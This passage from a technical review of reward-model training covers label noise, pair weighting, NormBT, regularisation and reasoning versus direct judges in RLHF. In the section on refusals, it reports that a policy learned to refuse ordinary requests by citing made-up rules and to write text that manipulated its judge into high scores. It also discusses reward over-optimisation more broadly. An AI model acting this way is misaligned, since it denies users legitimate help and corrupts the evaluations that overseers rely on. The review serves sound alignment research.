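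To test this, the team trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against six judges, with a stronger judge as the gold standard. Five were scalar judges that differed in how much of their training data came from the policy's own answers. The sixth ranked every pair as the gold judge did, but the team had compressed its scores. The table shows four of the six, with all scores scaled to the same range.

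| Judge | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the standard dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts with the policy's answers | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half of prompts with the policy's answers | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| No prompts with the policy's answers | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold ranking with compressed scores | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The judge with the gold ranking raised the gold score much more slowly than less accurate judges did. Across the six judges, the gain in gold score after one pass over the prompts correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the standard dataset. Its correlation with the average of variance and accuracy was highest, at 0.94. Six judges is a small sample, and the negative correlation arises partly because Razin and colleagues designed one of them to be accurate but slow. Accuracy still mattered in longer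 runs, where the gold score levelled off sooner under the imperfect judges and sometimes fell. In a second experiment, the judge with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score but not in the gold score, because it was inaccurate.

The table also supports the distinction between under-trained pairs and uncovered answers. The judge trained on none of the policy's answers was the most accurate of the five scalar judges on the standard dataset and the least accurate on the policy's own answers. Policies trained with judges of this kind performed poorly and tended to over-optimise. All five judges used the Bradley-Terry loss, so the objective can't explain the difference.

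*LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) describes later methods that sample training prompts in proportion to the variance of their rewards.

Variance speeds up learning in whatever direction the judge rewards. In the length example, the judge with a = 3 and b = 0 has a variance of 0.81 on the policy's two answers, and it favours the long wrong one. As likelihood training corrects the rare pairs, b rises to equal a, both answers get the same score, and the variance falls to zero. A policy trained at that point would learn nothing from those questions. At a = 3 and b = 6, the variance is 0.81 again, but the judge now favours the correct answer. Restoring the missing weight could therefore slow a policy down before it helps. Measuring the judge's accuracy on a fixed test set would not show which stage it had reached.

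## Can extra weight on badly fitted pairs make a judge worse?

A judge can fit a pair badly because the pair is hard or because its label is wrong, and the misalignment weight, 1 − q, is the same in both cases. Once a judge has learned the right rule, the pairs that annotators mislabelled have the most influence on its training.

### Ten wrong labels in a hundred

Suppose annotators mislabel 10 of 100 pairs at random, and a judge gives the truly better response a probability of 0.95 on every pair. Then q is 0.95 on the 90 correctly labelled pairs and 0.05 on the other 10. For a one-logit judge, the two groups push in opposite directions with these total weights:

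| Objective | 90 correct labels | 10 wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy | 4.3 | 0.5 |
| GRPO (large groups) | 19.6 | 2.2 |
| Likelihood | 4.5 | 9.5 |

Training by likelihood gives the 10 mislabelled pairs about twice the total weight of the 90 correctly labelled ones. The length-and-correctness example had the same proportions, but there the 10 badly fitted pairs were the ones the judge most needed to learn from.

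The damage depends on whether the judge can distinguish the mislabelled pairs. If it can't, likelihood training only lowers its probability for the better response to 0.9, the share of correct labels, and its rankings stay correct. If it can memorise individual pairs, it learns the wrong labels. In a judge with a separate logit for each pair, likelihood training raises q on a mislabelled pair from 0.05 to 0.5 about twice as fast as GRPO with large groups and about six times as fast as training on expected accuracy, at the same learning rate.

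Unlike likelihood, expected accuracy and GRPO also protect against random label errors. Flipping a label replaces q with 1 − q. Under expected accuracy, the values for the two labels, q and 1 − q, always add up to 1. Under GRPO with large groups, 2 arcsin √q and 2 arcsin √(1 − q) always add up to π. If annotators flip a random share e of the labels, either objective becomes (1 − 2e) times its noise-free value plus a constant, so the same judge remains the best one as long as e is below half. Statisticians call losses with such a constant sum symmetric, and *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) builds on earlier work showing that they withstand random label errors. These objectives push equally hard at q and at 1 − q, which causes both the protection and the neglect of under-trained pairs.

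Likelihood-trained judges tolerate random errors fairly well. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a judge based on Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.3% on RewardBench with the original labels and 75.7% when half of its training labels were random. In a noisy version of Aouad and colleagues' experiment, 33.6% of the 300,000 labels differed from the noise-free ones, but the gold score followed the same trend with the amount of data, with a slightly looser fit. Label noise can still affect the policy. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), adding 15% label noise to the proxy judges' training data lowered the gold score under every policy-training method compared.

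Real error rates are hard to measure. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), Pan, Yang and colleagues ran an automatic error-finding tool on five public datasets. It flagged between 1.4% and 47.8% of the examples, depending on the dataset, including 39.0% in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness collection. The 39.0% figure is probably too high. If 39% of the labels were wrong at random, a perfect judge would agree with only 61% of them, but Feng and colleagues' best judge agreed with 72.2% of the test labels in their Anthropic data. Pan and colleagues treat each response as a separate example, so the tool may also flag good answers that lost to better ones.

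### Soft labels

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) had already argued in *Iterative Data Smoothing* that likelihood training on noisy preferences causes both overfitting and over-optimisation. In their argument, a response wins its only comparison by luck, and only an infinite score gap fits that label perfectly. They prove that for any number of comparisons above 500, there is such a case in which, with probability at least 0.09, the judge's loss on new comparisons is arbitrarily large. A policy that follows the judge's scores then picks a response worth one point less than the best one.

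Their remedy changes the labels during training. Each label y starts at 1 for the response that the annotator preferred. After each pass over the data, the method moves it towards the judge's own opinion:

new y = (1 − β) × old y + β × q,

where β sets the speed. The judge then trains on the new label, which changes the pair weight from 1 − q to y − q. In the language-model experiments β was 0.7. A mislabelled pair at q = 0.05 starts with a weight of 0.95. If q stays there, the weight falls to 0.29 after one update and to 0.09 after two.

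This is nearly the opposite of Feng and colleagues' remedy, since the pairs on which the judge disagrees most with the label lose the most weight. The 10 useful pairs in the length-and-correctness example would also lose their effect if their labels moved toward 0.5 before the judge learned from them. Zhu and colleagues rely on timing to prevent this. The judge learns the order of two responses before their labels soften, provided the data compares them often. If the comparison is rare, the labels drift to 0.5 first and the judge keeps scoring the two equally, as it did at the start. So the method protects the judge from isolated errors, but it also discards correct labels on rarely compared pairs. A developer also has to stop training before the judge loses what it learned, because the only resting point in their mathematical model is one where every label is 0.5 and all scores are equal.

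Zhu and colleagues simulated 60 comparisons among 10 or 20 responses. Plain likelihood training overfitted, and so did the pessimistic method they had proposed earlier. With soft labels, the loss on new comparisons kept falling and the policy reached the best response. They ran only one random seed. They attribute the pessimistic method's failure to scores with no upper limit, since its guarantee requires one.

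Zhu and colleagues also trained judges with 125 million to 3 billion parameters on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, using a 6-billion-parameter judge to generate noisy labels. Plain likelihood training began to overfit after one or two passes, while the loss with soft labels continued to fall. Policies trained with PPO against the plain judges over-optimised within a few thousand steps, but the true score kept rising for policies trained against the soft-label judges. For each method, they used the judge with the lowest validation loss, so the plain judges had not yet overfitted badly. The gain therefore seems to come more from useful training after the first pass than from avoiding the damage of later passes. They acknowledge that bias in human preferences may contribute to both problems, but the labels in this experiment contained only random noise, and soft labels offer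 no obvious protection against an error that many annotators share.

Later work has mostly used a simpler method called label smoothing, which replaces every label of 1 with a fixed number such as 0.9. The weight becomes 0.9 − q, which stops the judge from growing overconfident but only reduces the weight on a mislabelled pair at q = 0.05 from 0.95 to 0.85. The results are mixed. *GRAM* (2025), which introduced the pairwise judge that Feng and colleagues used as a baseline, reports that its own form of smoothing raised accuracy from 68.4% to 70.6% on one test and from 82.1% to 83.6% on another. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary smoothing lowered the average RewardBench accuracy of scalar judges by 0.9 points with one base model and 2.3 with another.

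### Dropping the hardest pairs

A correctly labelled pair can also do harm if it is too hard for the model. Chengqian Gao and colleagues (2025; not the Leo Gao of the proxy-and-gold experiment) tested this in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate judge. DPO uses the Bradley-Terry loss, but a response's score is proportional to the log of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model. Each pair therefore gets a weight of 1 − q, as in a scalar judge.

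The team first measured difficulty by the training step after which a model reliably ranked a held-out pair correctly. Across 40 runs with four models and different samples of the data, models learned the pairs in much the same order. Because this measure takes a lot of compute, the team then used validation loss. They trained on half of the data, measured the loss on the other half, and averaged over three random splits. The two measures had a rank correlation of about 0.93.

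Dropping the hardest 40% to 50% of pairs improved all four models on both datasets. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with reference answers, the win rate of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model rose from 12.5% to 28.9%, and Llama 3 8B's rose from 15.5% to 25.3%. With a correction for length, the gains were 12.0 and 6.7 points. The figures for plain DPO come from another team's runs. Training on the easiest pairs in random order worked about as well as going from easy to hard, so the benefit came from leaving the hard ones out. However, the Mistral model's score on GSM8K, a mathematics test, fell from 30.4% to 14.5%, partly because it stopped using the required answer format. Keeping 60% of the data instead of 50% reversed most of that drop.

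Gao, Li and colleagues argue that the hard pairs exceed the model's capacity and are not mainly mislabelled. They found that the best share of data to keep rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion. Flipping the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs did not help, but it would have helped only if more than half of those labels were wrong, so this test can't rule out a large minority of errors. In a better test, they flipped only the labels that conflicted with a strong open judge's, which raised the length-corrected win rate by less than a point. Some of the hardest pairs clearly were mislabelled. In one, the user asked for punctuation in a single line about a ferry trip. The "preferred" response added a long description of the route, while the "rejected" one only punctuated the line.

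These results may not apply to judges, which only have to recognise the better response. Gao, Li and colleagues say they tested their principle only for DPO. Changing a DPO model's scores also changes how it writes, so training on a pair beyond its ability can directly damage its answers.

The one direct test on scalar judges found that badly fitted pairs were, on average, more useful for training than random ones. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) kept the 10% of pairs in which an already trained 8-billion-parameter model least clearly favoured the preferred response, including any that the model ranked against the label. On four datasets, Bradley-Terry judges trained on these pairs beat judges trained on a random 10% by 1.3 to 4.0 points on RewardBench, and came within 2.3 points of judges trained on all the data. But on the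 reasoning questions, the judge trained on the hardest tenth of the Skywork dataset scored only 61.4%, against 83.5% with all the data.

Qi and colleagues also found that hard pairs beat the full dataset for DPO on seven of eight measures. Like Gao, Li and colleagues, they used the UltraFeedback dataset, so the disagreement can't come only from the data. One difference is that Qi and colleagues measured difficulty with an outside model, which may rate different pairs as hard.

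Other studies don't settle the question. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reports that plain DPO did worse on pairs with small quality gaps, but argues that these pairs are useful if training handles them differently. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) sorted pairs into robust, ambiguous and non-robust groups. A judge trained only on the robust pairs produced a better policy than one trained on all the pairs. This result comes closest to supporting the case against extra weight, because the study used a Bradley-Terry judge and evaluated the resulting policy.

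### Similar responses get weak updates

Likelihood can also neglect the hard pairs that deserve attention. The full push on a pair also depends on the length of ∇z, and Xie and colleagues worked out what determines this length in a scalar judge. The last layer computes a score w·h + b from the response's internal representation h, a long list of numbers. For a preferred response with representation h₊ and a rejected one with h₋, the gradient on w has length

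(1 − q) × ‖h₊ − h₋‖.

The first factor is the prediction error, and the second is the distance between the two representations. Under a smoothness assumption, this distance also limits the gradient for the rest of the network. A misranked pair with q = 0.1 and a distance of 1 gives a push of 0.9. A correctly ranked pair with q = 0.7 and a distance of 5 gives 1.5.

Xie and colleagues confirmed the pattern by grouping pairs that had nearly equal prediction errors. Within each group, the gradient grew with distance. Reasoning pairs in RewardBench had the smallest distances and the weakest gradients, because a right and a wrong solution can be almost identical. In one pair, two programs for finding a number's largest prime factor differ by one letter. The correct program tests whether each divisor is prime, while the other tests the original number. The plain Bradley-Terry judge ranked this pair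 wrongly.

Their correction, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by

μ / (‖h₊ − h₋‖ + ε),

where μ is a running average of the distance and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A pair at half the average distance gets about twice its normal weight. The table shows RewardBench accuracy in per cent.

| Base model and data | Average, plain | Average, NormBT | Reasoning, plain | Reasoning, NormBT |
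|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | 72.3 | 73.6 | 75.4 | 80.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Unified-Feedback | 75.2 | 77.0 | 71.7 | 76.9 |
| Gemma 2B, Skywork | 78.6 | 80.1 | 77.5 | 80.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Skywork | 80.3 | 81.5 | 67.1 | 74.6 |

In a repeat with five random seeds and half the data, the average gain was 1.5 ± 0.6 points, and the gain on reasoning was 5.2 ± 2.1 points. NormBT judges also chose better answers in best-of-n sampling with up to 402 candidates, as measured by a 7-billion-parameter gold judge. Xie and colleagues did not train a policy with reinforcement learning.

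The NormBT correction carries the same risk as the misalignment weight. Two responses may be close because they differ in one decisive detail, or because they are near-duplicates and the label is arbitrary. Xie and colleagues removed pairs with identical ratings and warn that NormBT could amplify noise in less carefully prepared data.

BTPO has no such correction, so its judges could also learn slowly from pairs of similar responses. Written reasoning might reduce the problem. If the judge describes a bug in one program and finds none in the other, the two texts it then rates are quite different.

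### Scores that keep spreading

In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied the pairs that the judge already fits. Likelihood training keeps widening the score gaps on these pairs. They found that the weights in the final layer hardly grow, and that the gaps widen because the representations of the two responses move apart. They attribute poor accuracy on new data to the resulting spread in the size of the representations. They call this over-optimisation, but they define it by the judge's accuracy on unseen prompts and responses, so the diagnosis is mainly about overfitting.

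In these tests, an open judge called ArmoRM supplied the gold labels. The rank correlation between a plain Bradley-Terry judge and ArmoRM fell from 0.705 to 0.587 when the responses came from models absent from the training data. A loss that pushed scores apart even harder did worse than the plain one, which fits the diagnosis.

Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds a penalty to the loss:

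λ × (average of all scores in the batch)²,

where λ sets its strength. Hong and colleagues write that the penalty pushes on each score in proportion to its own size. But the derivative of the formula is proportional to the batch average and is the same for every score, so a batch with scores of +10 and −10 gets no penalty. Over many random batches, the penalty does discourage pairs whose scores are both very high or both very low. It doesn't act directly on the gap within a pair, so why it helps is less clear than the paper suggests.

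Regularising the judge helped the policy in their experiments. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with RLOO against 3-billion-parameter judges. With the plain judge, the gold score stalled in the second half of training, although the judge's own score kept rising. With the regularised judge, the gold score kept improving. In a second experiment, with judges based on Llama 3.1 8B, training against the regularised judge led to answers 39% shorter than training against the plain one, and the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 9.0% instead of 8.4%. The plain judge in that experiment was another team's published model, so other differences in training may have contributed.

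The regulariser improved static accuracy only on some pairs. On RM-Bench, the version used for the policy raised accuracy on the hard pairs from 47.8% to 52.1% but lowered it on the easy ones from 88.4% to 85.0%, so the overall score barely changed. When Xie and colleagues tried the same regulariser on Gemma 2B, the RewardBench average did not change and the reasoning score fell by a point.

### Telling a hard pair from a mislabelled one

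A low q becomes better evidence of a wrong label as the judge improves. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong and the judge's errors are independent of the annotators'. If the judge ranks 80% of pairs correctly, annotators' mistakes cause about 31% of its disagreements with the labels. If it ranks 95% correctly, that share rises to about 68%. The misalignment weight therefore becomes less useful and more dangerous as training continues. Real errors are not independent, however. *Curriculum-RLAIF* (2025) reports that a large model labelling pairs made more mistakes on the difficult ones, so many pairs are likely to be both hard and mislabelled.

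Pan and colleagues look for labels that contradict those of similar examples. Their method matches the judge's predictions to the labelled data but leaves a chosen share of the examples unmatched, so the worst-fitting examples drop out of training. On artificial data, leaving out 40% removed all the wrong labels. But a developer has to choose that share without knowing the true error rate, and a correct exception to a common pattern can look like an error. The two prime-factor programs are close neighbours with opposite labels, so this kind of filter might discard the pairs to which NormBT gives extra weight.

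Comparing judges of different sizes can help separate hard pairs from mislabelled ones. Gao, Li and colleagues found that larger models could make use of harder pairs, so a pair that a small judge gets wrong and a larger one gets right is probably hard. If judges of every size disagree with a pair's label, the label is more likely to be wrong. This test fails if all the judges share a bias, such as a preference for long answers.

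The most reliable method is to check the label again, and q can at least help a developer choose which pairs to check. For the prime-factor programs, running both on a few numbers shows whether the label is right. For a matter of taste, the developer can ask several more annotators about the pairs with the lowest q. If they agree with the original label, the pair should keep its extra weight. If they reject it, the developer should change the label. If they disagree with each other, the developer should train the judge to predict the share of annotators who prefer each response.

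## What happens when a policy is trained against a generative judge?

Two 2026 studies trained policies against two kinds of generative judge: reasoning judges, and direct judges, which give a verdict without writing out any reasoning. Both studies used the proxy-and-gold design, but they reached opposite conclusions about which kind works better. Raychev and colleagues found that policies usually did better under direct judges. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used the gold judge's scores to measure over-optimisation and found that it was severe against direct judges and much less so against reasoning judges.

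### Stories judged with and without reasoning

Raychev and colleagues worked on creative writing, where no program can check an answer. Their data consists of pairs of Reddit stories written in reply to the same prompt, and the story with more votes counts as preferred. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 21,000 pairs to serve as the gold judge, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used it to relabel about 21,800 pairs for training proxy judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

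The direct proxy judges were trained by supervised fine-tuning, a form of likelihood training that raises the log-probability of the correct verdict. The reasoning judges were trained by GRPO, with eight thoughts for each ordering of a pair and a reward of 1 for a correct verdict. The team added a bonus for correct verdicts when the majority was right in both orders, but point out that it had almost no effect. Within a group, the bonus doubled either every correct reward or none, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancelled the doubling. The reasoning judges therefore got, in effect, the plain right-or-wrong reward that Feng and colleagues criticise.

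The policies were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, trained by online DPO. Ordinary DPO uses a fixed set of preference pairs, but in online DPO the policy writes two new stories for each prompt and the proxy judge compares them in both orders. If the two verdicts contradict each other, the trainer drops the pair. Otherwise, the DPO loss makes the winner more likely.

The team saved new stories from the policy every ten steps, and the gold judge later compared them with other stories. The team then converted the results into Elo ratings, the scale used in chess, on which a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%.

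### More accurate judges, lower-rated stories

The reasoning judges had higher static accuracy than the direct judges at every size. At 4 billion parameters, GRPO with outcome rewards raised the reasoning judge's accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%. Even so, policies trained against direct judges reached a higher peak gold rating in seven of the eight settings compared.

| Policy | Judge | Direct judge's lead at the peak (Elo) | 95% interval | Implied win rate |
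|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 | 45% |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 | 66% |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 | 56% |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 | 70% |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 | 69% |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 | 56% |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 | 82% |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 | 85% |

The direct judges lead by 126 points on average. The lead is 107 points if each run is represented by its five best snapshots instead of its single best, and the direct judges still win seven of eight. Five of the intervals exclude zero, but the intervals account only for random variation in the gold judge's comparisons. Each setting has only one training run per kind of judge, and a second run could give a different result.

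The policies also lost less of their gains under direct judges, falling 60 points on average from peak to final snapshot, compared with 130 under reasoning judges. At those averages, the final policy would beat its own best version in 41% of comparisons under a direct judge and 32% under a reasoning judge.

In one especially clear case of over-optimisation, the gold rating of a 4-billion-parameter policy trained against a reasoning judge of the same size fell from 803 at step 320 to 501 at step 460, while its rating from that judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972. The gold ratings are noisy, and this policy's was 577 only ten steps before the end, but the fall from 803 is much larger than the change from 577 to 501.

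Larger policies declined sooner under the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The largest policy peaked at about step 130, the 4-billion-parameter policy at about step 320, and the two smallest near the end of training. A more capable policy may find a judge's mistakes faster, although Gao and colleagues saw no such effect with scalar judges.

The direct judges may not have reached their limit. In a separate set of runs with a direct judge, lowering β, the strength of DPO's penalty for distance from the starting model, from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122. Since the policies still gained so much from moving further, they had probably not reached the point where the judge's mistakes dominate.

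### The checkpoint at 79.2%

Raychev and colleagues also saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several points in its training and trained a policy against each version. The judge's static accuracy rose from 79.2% after 250 steps to 82.3% after 300, but the policy trained against the 250-step version was better.

This comparison avoids some of the problems of the main one, because both versions of the judge write out their reasoning and were trained with GRPO. Ordinary overfitting can't explain the result, since accuracy on held-out pairs was still rising. The judge got better at judging stories written by people but worse at judging the policy's. GRPO's pair weights might contribute, because most pairs are well-trained late in training and GRPO keeps training on them more strongly than likelihood training does. But the experiments tested intermediate versions only for reasoning judges,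 so a likelihood-trained judge might also get worse after a certain point. With so few runs, the ranking of two neighbouring versions could also be due to chance.

How a judge's mistakes affect a policy depends on which pairs it gets wrong, which static accuracy doesn't measure. Let Δ be the increase in the better story's log-probability over training minus the increase in the worse story's. Raychev and colleagues show that a wrong verdict changes the DPO gradient on that pair by β∇Δ, whose size and direction differ from pair to pair. Suppose one judge is wrong on 20 of 100 pairs, and half of its mistakes favour the longer story and half the shorter. A second judge is wrong on only 10, but all of its mistakes favour the longer story. The first judge's mistakes largely cancel out, while the second's all push the policy towards longer stories.

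Two judges can also leave the policy with different pairs to learn from, because the trainer drops contradictory verdicts. The reward variance that Razin and colleagues studied probably matters less here, since online DPO uses only which story won, not the size of any score gap.

### A gold judge much like the direct judges

Like the direct proxies, the gold judge is a direct Qwen3 judge trained by supervised fine-tuning, so they may share its biases. If so, some of the direct proxies' lead comes from resembling the gold judge rather than from better stories.

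To check this, Raychev and colleagues had a second judge, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, compare the best stories from two of the settings. Policies trained against direct judges won 42 of 80 comparisons: 17 of 40 with 4-billion-parameter judges and 25 of 40 with 14-billion-parameter ones. They call this inconclusive, but it does suggest that the gold judge's ratings overstated the lead. Those ratings imply win rates of 69% and 82% in these two settings, or about 60 wins in 80, whereas the 95% interval around the actual result is 42% to 63%. The two figures needn't match exactly, because the second judge had its own criteria and judged each pair only once. However, it is also another direct Qwen3 judge, so if anything it should have favoured the policies trained against direct judges.

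The best-rated stories were also repetitive. When the policy and judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the policy trained against the direct judge, at its peak, shared the same opening line. A judge that sees two stories at a time can't penalise this repetition, but a person who asked for several stories would notice it immediately.

### Judges that copy the gold judge's reasoning

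Liu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, used prompts from a broad public collection instead of story prompts. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI whose reasoning other developers can read. It scored responses from 0 to 9, which produced about 164,000 training examples. The proxy judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

The direct judges learned to predict the gold score by supervised fine-tuning. The reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion parameters, trained in two stages. They first learned by supervised fine-tuning to reproduce the gold judge's thoughts and scores, a step known as distillation. Then they trained with GRPO on the reward

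1 − (predicted score − gold score)² / 81,

or −1 for an invalid score. A prediction one point off earns 0.99 and one three points off earns 0.89. Liu and colleagues say that the GRPO stage helped mainly by fixing the format: it cut the share of malformed outputs from 5–10% to under 1%.

They then trained three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps of GRPO, normally without a KL penalty. Both the training judge and the gold judge scored the policies' responses to 1,000 new prompts. The table shows each judge's agreement with the gold judge (100 is perfect, 0 is chance) and how the policies' gold scores changed.

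| Judge | Training | Agreement | Gold score of the policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, 14B | Likelihood | 87.8 | Rose, then collapsed |
| Direct, 14B, with criteria written by the gold judge | Likelihood | 89.7 | Rose, then collapsed |
| Reasoning, 4B | Distillation, then GRPO | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| Reasoning, 8B | Distillation, then GRPO | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| Reasoning, 4B | GRPO only | 85.1 | Over-optimised |
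| Reasoning, 8B | GRPO only | 86.0 | Over-optimised |

Policies trained against direct judges of every size ended with low gold scores and near-perfect scores from the training judge. A larger direct judge delayed the collapse in gold score and allowed a higher peak. Adding a KL penalty, tested at four strengths, did not prevent the collapse. The smallest reasoning judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, did better than its direct counterpart, but its policies' gold scores also eventually declined.

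Static agreement with the gold judge was a poor predictor of training results here too. The 14-billion-parameter direct judge agreed with the gold judge more often than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, but only the policies trained against the reasoning judge kept their gold scores.

Longer thoughts also reduced over-optimisation. The team distilled three versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge from gold thoughts of different lengths, and these judges wrote 43, 200 and 982 tokens on average. Over-optimisation was worst with the 43-token judge and mildest with the 982-token judge. Their agreement scores were 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3, so for these three judges static agreement and usefulness did rise together.

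### High scores for refusing to answer

When policies were trained against the reasoning judges, gold scores rose slowly for about 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply. To find out why, Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from one of the high-scoring policies, based on Llama 3.1 8B. The policy had started refusing ordinary requests, citing rules it had made up and adding text that presented the refusal as a good answer. The gold judge gave these outputs high marks, even though its instructions warned about answers written to manipulate a judge. Several rounds of stricter instructions did not fix this.

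The same policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with a baseline model's. OpenAI's o3, a far stronger model, scored 92.4%. On the benchmark's harder technical prompts, the policy scored only 39.1%. A policy trained against a pairwise reasoning judge reached 90.8% and 86.2% on the two parts, also by manipulating the judge.

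So the rising gold scores don't show that reasoning judges prevented over-optimisation. Quality fell under both kinds of judge, but the gold scores showed the drop only under the direct ones. Direct judges caused more severe reward hacking as measured by gpt-oss-120b's scores, but these experiments can't establish that the same is true of the answers themselves. The 2022 Anthropic experiment with two halves of a dataset had the same limitation.

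Distillation may explain why the policy's tricks also worked on the gold judge. A judge trained to reproduce another judge's reasoning probably picks up its weaknesses too, so a trick that works on the copy is likely to work on the original. The judges trained by GRPO alone were not trained on the gold judge's reasoning. They had different weaknesses, and the tricks that worked on them did not work on the gold judge. Liu and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion from the same comparison, that supervising a judge's reasoning can be critical, and the gold scores are consistent with both interpretations.

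### Why the two studies disagree

Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges with GRPO alone, while Liu and colleagues' main judges started with distillation. When Liu and colleagues also used GRPO alone, the advantage of reasoning disappeared. The two studies therefore nearly agree about reasoning judges trained only by outcome rewards. These judges were no safer than direct ones in the March study and usually worse in the October one.

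In both studies, the better-rated policies were trained against the proxy judges that most resembled the gold judge. A direct gold judge gave higher ratings to policies trained against direct proxies, and a reasoning gold judge gave higher ratings to policies trained against proxies that had learned from its reasoning. Neither team scored its policies with a gold judge of the opposite kind, which would have helped to show whether the policies were better or had only been trained against a judge similar to the gold judge.

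The amount of optimisation also differed. Raychev and colleagues trained for about 460 steps with a penalty for distance built into the DPO loss, while Liu and colleagues trained for up to 1,200 steps, mostly without one. Steps in the two set-ups aren't equivalent, but if Liu and colleagues had stopped at step 600, they would have seen modest, steady gains and might never have found the trick. Training in the story experiment may also have ended before the policies developed a similar trick.

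### Which comparisons hold the judge's format fixed?

To test whether neglected pairs cause over-optimisation, researchers would need to train the same kind of judge with two different objectives, then train a policy against each resulting judge. The table shows which kinds of judge each team used to train policies.

| Judge | Objective | Raychev and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
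| Direct | Likelihood | Yes | Yes |
| Direct | GRPO | No | No |
| Reasoning | GRPO only | Yes | Yes |
| Reasoning | Likelihood on gold thoughts, then GRPO | No | Yes |

The objective and the reasoning both change in the story experiment, as Raychev and colleagues acknowledge. We would expect their result if GRPO left more exploitable mistakes in the judge, but writing thoughts could equally have caused it.

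Part of the result also doesn't fit the account well. If GRPO neglects the pairs that a judge gets wrong, GRPO-trained judges should make more mistakes on new pairs of the same kind, but these judges made fewer. The account could still hold if their remaining mistakes had more in common, as with the judge that rewards length, because a policy could then exploit them more easily. Testing this would require q on individual pairs, but the study compares only overall accuracy.

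Both kinds of judge in Liu and colleagues' main comparison learned mostly by likelihood, and the short GRPO stage mainly repaired the format of the reasoning judges, so the comparison doesn't contrast likelihood with GRPO. The direct judges are more informative. When a judge learns by likelihood to choose among ten scores, the gradient on the correct score's logit has magnitude 1 − p, where p is the probability the judge gives that score. This is the counterpart of the misalignment weight. Direct judges of all four sizes were trained with this weight, and the policies over-optimised against all of them. The judges were trained on single scored responses rather than preference pairs, but it is hard to see why that would remove any protection the weight provided. Restoring the weight is therefore not enough to prevent over-optimisation.

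The comparison between the two ways of training reasoning judges comes closest to isolating the effect of the training objective. Both judges write thoughts, but only one had a likelihood stage, in which it was distilled from the gold judge. Policies trained against that judge had higher gold scores, which seems to favour likelihood, but distillation also supplied hundreds of tokens of the gold judge's reasoning for each response, far more information than a single score contains. The GRPO reward was graded, so the formula for GRPO's pair weight under right-or-wrong rewards doesn't apply exactly. The highest gold scores went to refusals, so a higher gold score is weak evidence of a better judge.

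### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Outcome rewards can also damage a reasoning judge independently of pair weights. The judge receives the reward for a correct verdict regardless of its reasoning, so it can learn to reach that verdict by a shortcut.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared RRM-32B and Qwen3 14B, two open reasoning judges with almost the same static accuracy. They scored 74.7% and 74.1% on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences with written explanations. An 8-billion-parameter policy kept improving when trained against Qwen3 14B, but against RRM-32B its performance collapsed while its reward kept rising. Gemini 3 Pro then checked whether each correct verdict rested on the same grounds as a reference explanation. On HelpSteer3, 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts failed, compared with 40.0% of Qwen3 14B's.

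Training Qwen3 14B as a judge on verdicts alone raised its accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5%, but it also raised the share of correct verdicts with the wrong reasons from 40.0% to 46.9%. When the judge earned a reward only if both its verdict and its reasons were right, accuracy reached 76.3% and the share fell to 29.2%. Training used PPO, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation can't have caused the increase in wrong reasons.

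Across the judges tested, static accuracy on three benchmarks correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the average performance of the policies trained against those judges. The share of pairs on which a judge gave both the right verdict and the right reasons correlated with that performance at 0.92 to 0.96. These figures come from only a handful of judges, several of which were trained with the paper's own method.

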